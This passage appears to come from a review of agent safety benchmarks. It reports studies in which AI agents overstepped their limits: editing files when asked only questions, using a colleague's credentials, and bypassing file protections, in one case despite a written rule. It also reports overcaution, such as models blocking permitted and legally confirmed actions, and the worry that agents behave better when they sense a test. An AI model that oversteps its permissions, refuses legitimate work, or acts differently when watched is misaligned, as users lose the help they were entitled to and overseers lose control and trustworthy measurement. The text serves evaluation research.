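A fixed set of scenarios may miss an agent's weaknesses. *SNARE*, which shares several authors with OverEager-Gen, describes a test designed to find them. The test sorts 1,000 scenarios into 120 groups by the kind of overreach and by how the scenario expresses permission, which ranges from an explicit yes to silence to an explicit no. For each combination of agent and model, 360 of the 500 runs cover all 24 kinds of overreach. The other 140 go mainly to the groups where that agent has overreached most often so far.

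The test also adds pressure, such as a claim that a demonstration starts in five minutes or tempting extra files. Over 10,000 runs, agents overreached 19.51% of the time, with rates from 4.8% to 57.2% for individual combinations. On the 12 combinations that both benchmarks covered, the average was 22% in this test and about 10% in the earlier one.

The ranking changed too. OpenHands went from the lowest rates of overeager runs to the highest, averaging 36%, and its rate with Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 1.1% to 42.8%. The agent is very unlikely to have become that much worse between the tests. The new test counts a run as overeager if any file appears or disappears, so an agent fails even if it leaves behind a harmless notes file or makes a change the user would have welcomed. The researchers acknowledge that this inflates the rate.

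The added pressure raises a similar doubt, because it can append "Feel free to clean up anything else" to a request without changing the traps. A user who wrote that has arguably widened the agent's permission, so an agent that cleans up more may be following instructions. Nineteen scenarios caught every combination that ran them, including five in which the user had supposedly given explicit permission. These scenarios may have exposed a weakness that all the agents share, or they may enforce a rule that ordinary work can't avoid breaking.

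The adaptive part probably contributed less than the name suggests, because the rate of overreach didn't rise during the runs as the test adapted to find more of it. SNARE does give evidence that a low score on one fixed test set doesn't establish that an agent is safe. But it acknowledges that its rates don't measure how often agents overreach in ordinary use. Suppose an agent overreaches in half of its database migrations and in 5% of everything else. If migrations are 1% of its work, its true rate is about 5.5%, but a test that spent half its runs on migrations would report 27.5%.

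### When the agent knows it is a test

An agent that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Any invented scenario carries this risk, since a folder with five files and one obvious temptation doesn't look much like a real project. Lim and Neo designed Continuation Audits to reduce the problem by starting from work that really happened.

Researchers took 100 real coding sessions in which nobody had found misbehaviour. A language model chose a natural place to stop each one. A second model, the auditor, then continued the session for up to three exchanges, writing the user's messages and the results of the agent's commands. It steered the session towards one of three situations: the user only asks questions, the agent's credentials fail while a colleague's are accessible, or the agent has no permission to change a file it needs. A third language model, the judge, read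 the whole session but scored only the new part. Testing three agents this way produced 900 audits.

To measure realism, Lim and Neo had a judge compare transcripts with other real sessions and choose the more realistic of each pair. It chose the original sessions 43% of the time, which is the score a fully realistic transcript should get, since those sessions were real. It chose the continuations 42% of the time, and audits in which the auditor invented the whole scenario 29% of the time. The continuations were therefore about as convincing to this judge as real work, but the comparison rests on only ten of the 100 sessions.

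In 5 of the 900 audits, an agent seemed unsure whether the situation was real, and no agent said outright that it was being tested. One of the 100 real sessions was flagged for the same doubt. This is reassuring, although an agent can suspect a test without writing it down. The sessions had also begun with Claude, while the agents under test were other models, so an agent might have noticed that it hadn't written the earlier messages attributed to it.

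When users only asked questions, Kimi K3 changed files in 31 of 100 audits, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. The agents used a colleague's credentials less often, in 1 to 6 of 100 audits, but that rate is probably too low because in some audits the agent never came across the credentials and so couldn't misuse them. Leaving those audits out would give a better rate.

In the third situation, when no written rule forbade it, the agents got around the file's protection in 87 to 94 of 100 audits. Those figures include both agents that would ignore a limit and agents that thought the protection was a mistake. Only the repeat with a written rule separates the two groups, and Kimi K3 was the only agent that still broke that rule.

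### What counts as doing something?

The count for the questions-only situation is the least certain of the three. Lim and Neo had a person check ten audits from each situation without seeing the judge's verdict. The person agreed with the judge on every case they could decide in the other two situations, but on only seven of ten in the questions-only situation (kappa = 0.44).

In all three disagreements, the agent had edited a file while answering a question, but had changed only comments or documentation, which don't affect how the program runs. The person let these edits pass. The judge's instructions count any edit, so Lim and Neo consider the judge correct and kept the strict standard.

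That makes clear what the figure means, but not whether users would mind the edits. The person who let the edits pass may have reacted much as a developer would. Lim and Neo estimate that only 55% of the audits the judge flagged would count by that person's standard. Applying that rate to Kimi K3 would reduce its figure from 31 in 100 to about 17, though ten audits are far too few to rely on. A fairer report would give one count for any edit and another for edits that change what the program does.

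### The agent that never acts

An agent that refused every request would get a perfect score on any test that measures only overreach, because it would set off no traps, use nobody's credentials and change no protected files. Lim and Neo's general judge has instructions to ignore excessive questions and refusals, so it couldn't distinguish such an agent from an ideal one.

*AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) used matched tasks that separately varied whether an action looked risky and whether the agent had permission for it. GPT-5.5 acted safely in 99.5% of the tasks that looked routine but weren't allowed, so it would seem nearly flawless on that measure alone. However, it completed only 28.7% of the tasks that looked risky but were allowed. A version of Qwen with its safety training removed, by contrast, acted safely in only 66.4% of the first kind of task but completed 90.2%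 of the second.

Serdar and Mertayak (2026) found a similar imbalance in *SteerBench-Work*. They showed models a proposed action with the relevant evidence and asked whether it should proceed. Across 30 combinations of model and settings, the models held back 28.1% of the work that should have gone ahead and allowed 1.0% of the work that shouldn't. A program that always held back would have scored 47.2%, because holding back was correct in nearly half the scenarios.

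Some of the scenarios resemble famous failures but reverse the evidence. In one scenario, an agent is about to send debt notices to 12,400 people using a method that a legal review has found unlawful, and all 30 combinations stopped the agent. In the reversed version, the agent is about to send a single notice after checks have confirmed the legal authority, the records and the procedure. Twenty-four of the 30 stopped the agent here too, apparently reacting to the subject rather than the evidence.

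These results appear to conflict with the many studies in which agents do too much, partly because judging an action is a different task from carrying one out. Pochampally gave ten models the same 48 scenarios, both as actions to judge and as tasks to carry out with tools. Every model asked the user less often when carrying out the tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of its judgements but only 4.2% of its working sessions. The two formats differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear, but researchers who want to know how an agent behaves during a task need to observe it doing one.

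The agents that acted more often in Ji and colleagues' study show the same trade-off. The one running DeepSeek V4 acted most often and had the highest share of fully correct runs (36.8%), but also the highest share that acted on a wrong target (31.8%).

Overall agreement with human judgement can hide both problems. Pochampally wrote a three-line program that judged scenarios by looking for certain words, such as those that suggest risk. It agreed with the students on 69.1% of scenarios, a higher rate than eight of the ten models achieved. Only matched pairs of scenarios, which differed in one important respect such as whether a deletion could be undone, revealed that the program was not assessing permission. It changed its answer in just 9 of the 48 pairs.

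### Testing for both errors

A two-sided test needs a better record of intention than any of the three substitutes provides. The simplest improvement is to have people write down what they want before the system does anything. Someone using a keyboard can note the word they are about to type. Someone who asks an agent to "clean up old branches" can first mark the ones they are willing to lose. Users then set the limits themselves, before a suggestion can influence them.

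Several people should mark the same list of branches. If nearly all of them agree, there is a right answer for the agent to find. The agent should ask when they are divided, so the test should allow questions. Zhang and colleagues' simulated user is a good model because it answers the agent's questions but never volunteers where the limits are.

Some trials should be hard for the system. One group should have unlikely targets, such as a pill bottle, because a system that relies heavily on its prior will do well only when the target is likely. Another group should include a cue partway through for the user to switch targets. In those trials, a completion should count as an override only if the system acts against the new wish after the user has expressed it. Irreversible actions the system took before then should be counted separately.

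The test then produces two rates. The override rate is the share of trials in which the system did something other than what the user had recorded. The missed-help rate is the share in which the system gave no help, although the user wanted it and the system could have given it. Here are invented results for two robot arms over 200 trials each. The users want help in every trial, and each cell shows overrides, then missed help.

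| Type of trial | Bold arm | Cautious arm |
|---|---|---|
| 120 with the usual target | 2 and 4 | 0 and 30 |
| 40 with an unlikely target | 24 and 4 | 4 and 16 |
| 40 with a change of mind | 28 and 2 | 6 and 16 |
| All 200 | 54 and 10 | 10 and 62 |

The bold arm has an override rate of 27% and misses 5% of the chances to help. The cautious arm has an override rate of 5% and misses 31% of the chances. An arm that never moved would have an override rate of 0% but miss every chance to help, so it could no longer pass.

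Counting only successes would have hidden the difference, since the bold arm gave the right help 136 times and the cautious one 128 times. Testing only the usual target would have been worse, because the bold arm would have succeeded in 95% of trials and the cautious one in 75%, and the test would have missed that the bold arm overrides people in 60% of trials where they want something unusual.

In this test, the bold arm causes 44 more overrides and the cautious arm misses 52 more chances to help. The cautious arm is therefore better only if an override is more than about 1.2 times as bad as a missed chance to help.

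But the test deliberately includes many hard trials. Suppose that in daily life 90% of reaches are for the usual target, 5% are for an unlikely one and 5% involve a change of mind. The bold arm would then override its user 8% of the time and miss 3.75% of the chances to help, while the cautious arm would override its user 1.25% of the time and miss 26.5% of the chances. An override would now have to be about 3.4 times as bad as a missed chance to help before the cautious arm was the better choice. Reporting results for each type of trial lets a designer redo this calculation for the people who will use the arm.

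The number of questions the agent asks needs its own column in the results, because an agent that asked about everything and then followed the user's replies would have no overrides and no missed help, yet would be exhausting to use. Severity needs one too, since choosing the wrong mug and deleting a database each count as one override. Even so, 200 trials are too few to reliably catch the worst mistakes. An agent that destroyed somebody's work once in a thousand requests would have about an 82% chance of completing all 200 without doing so.
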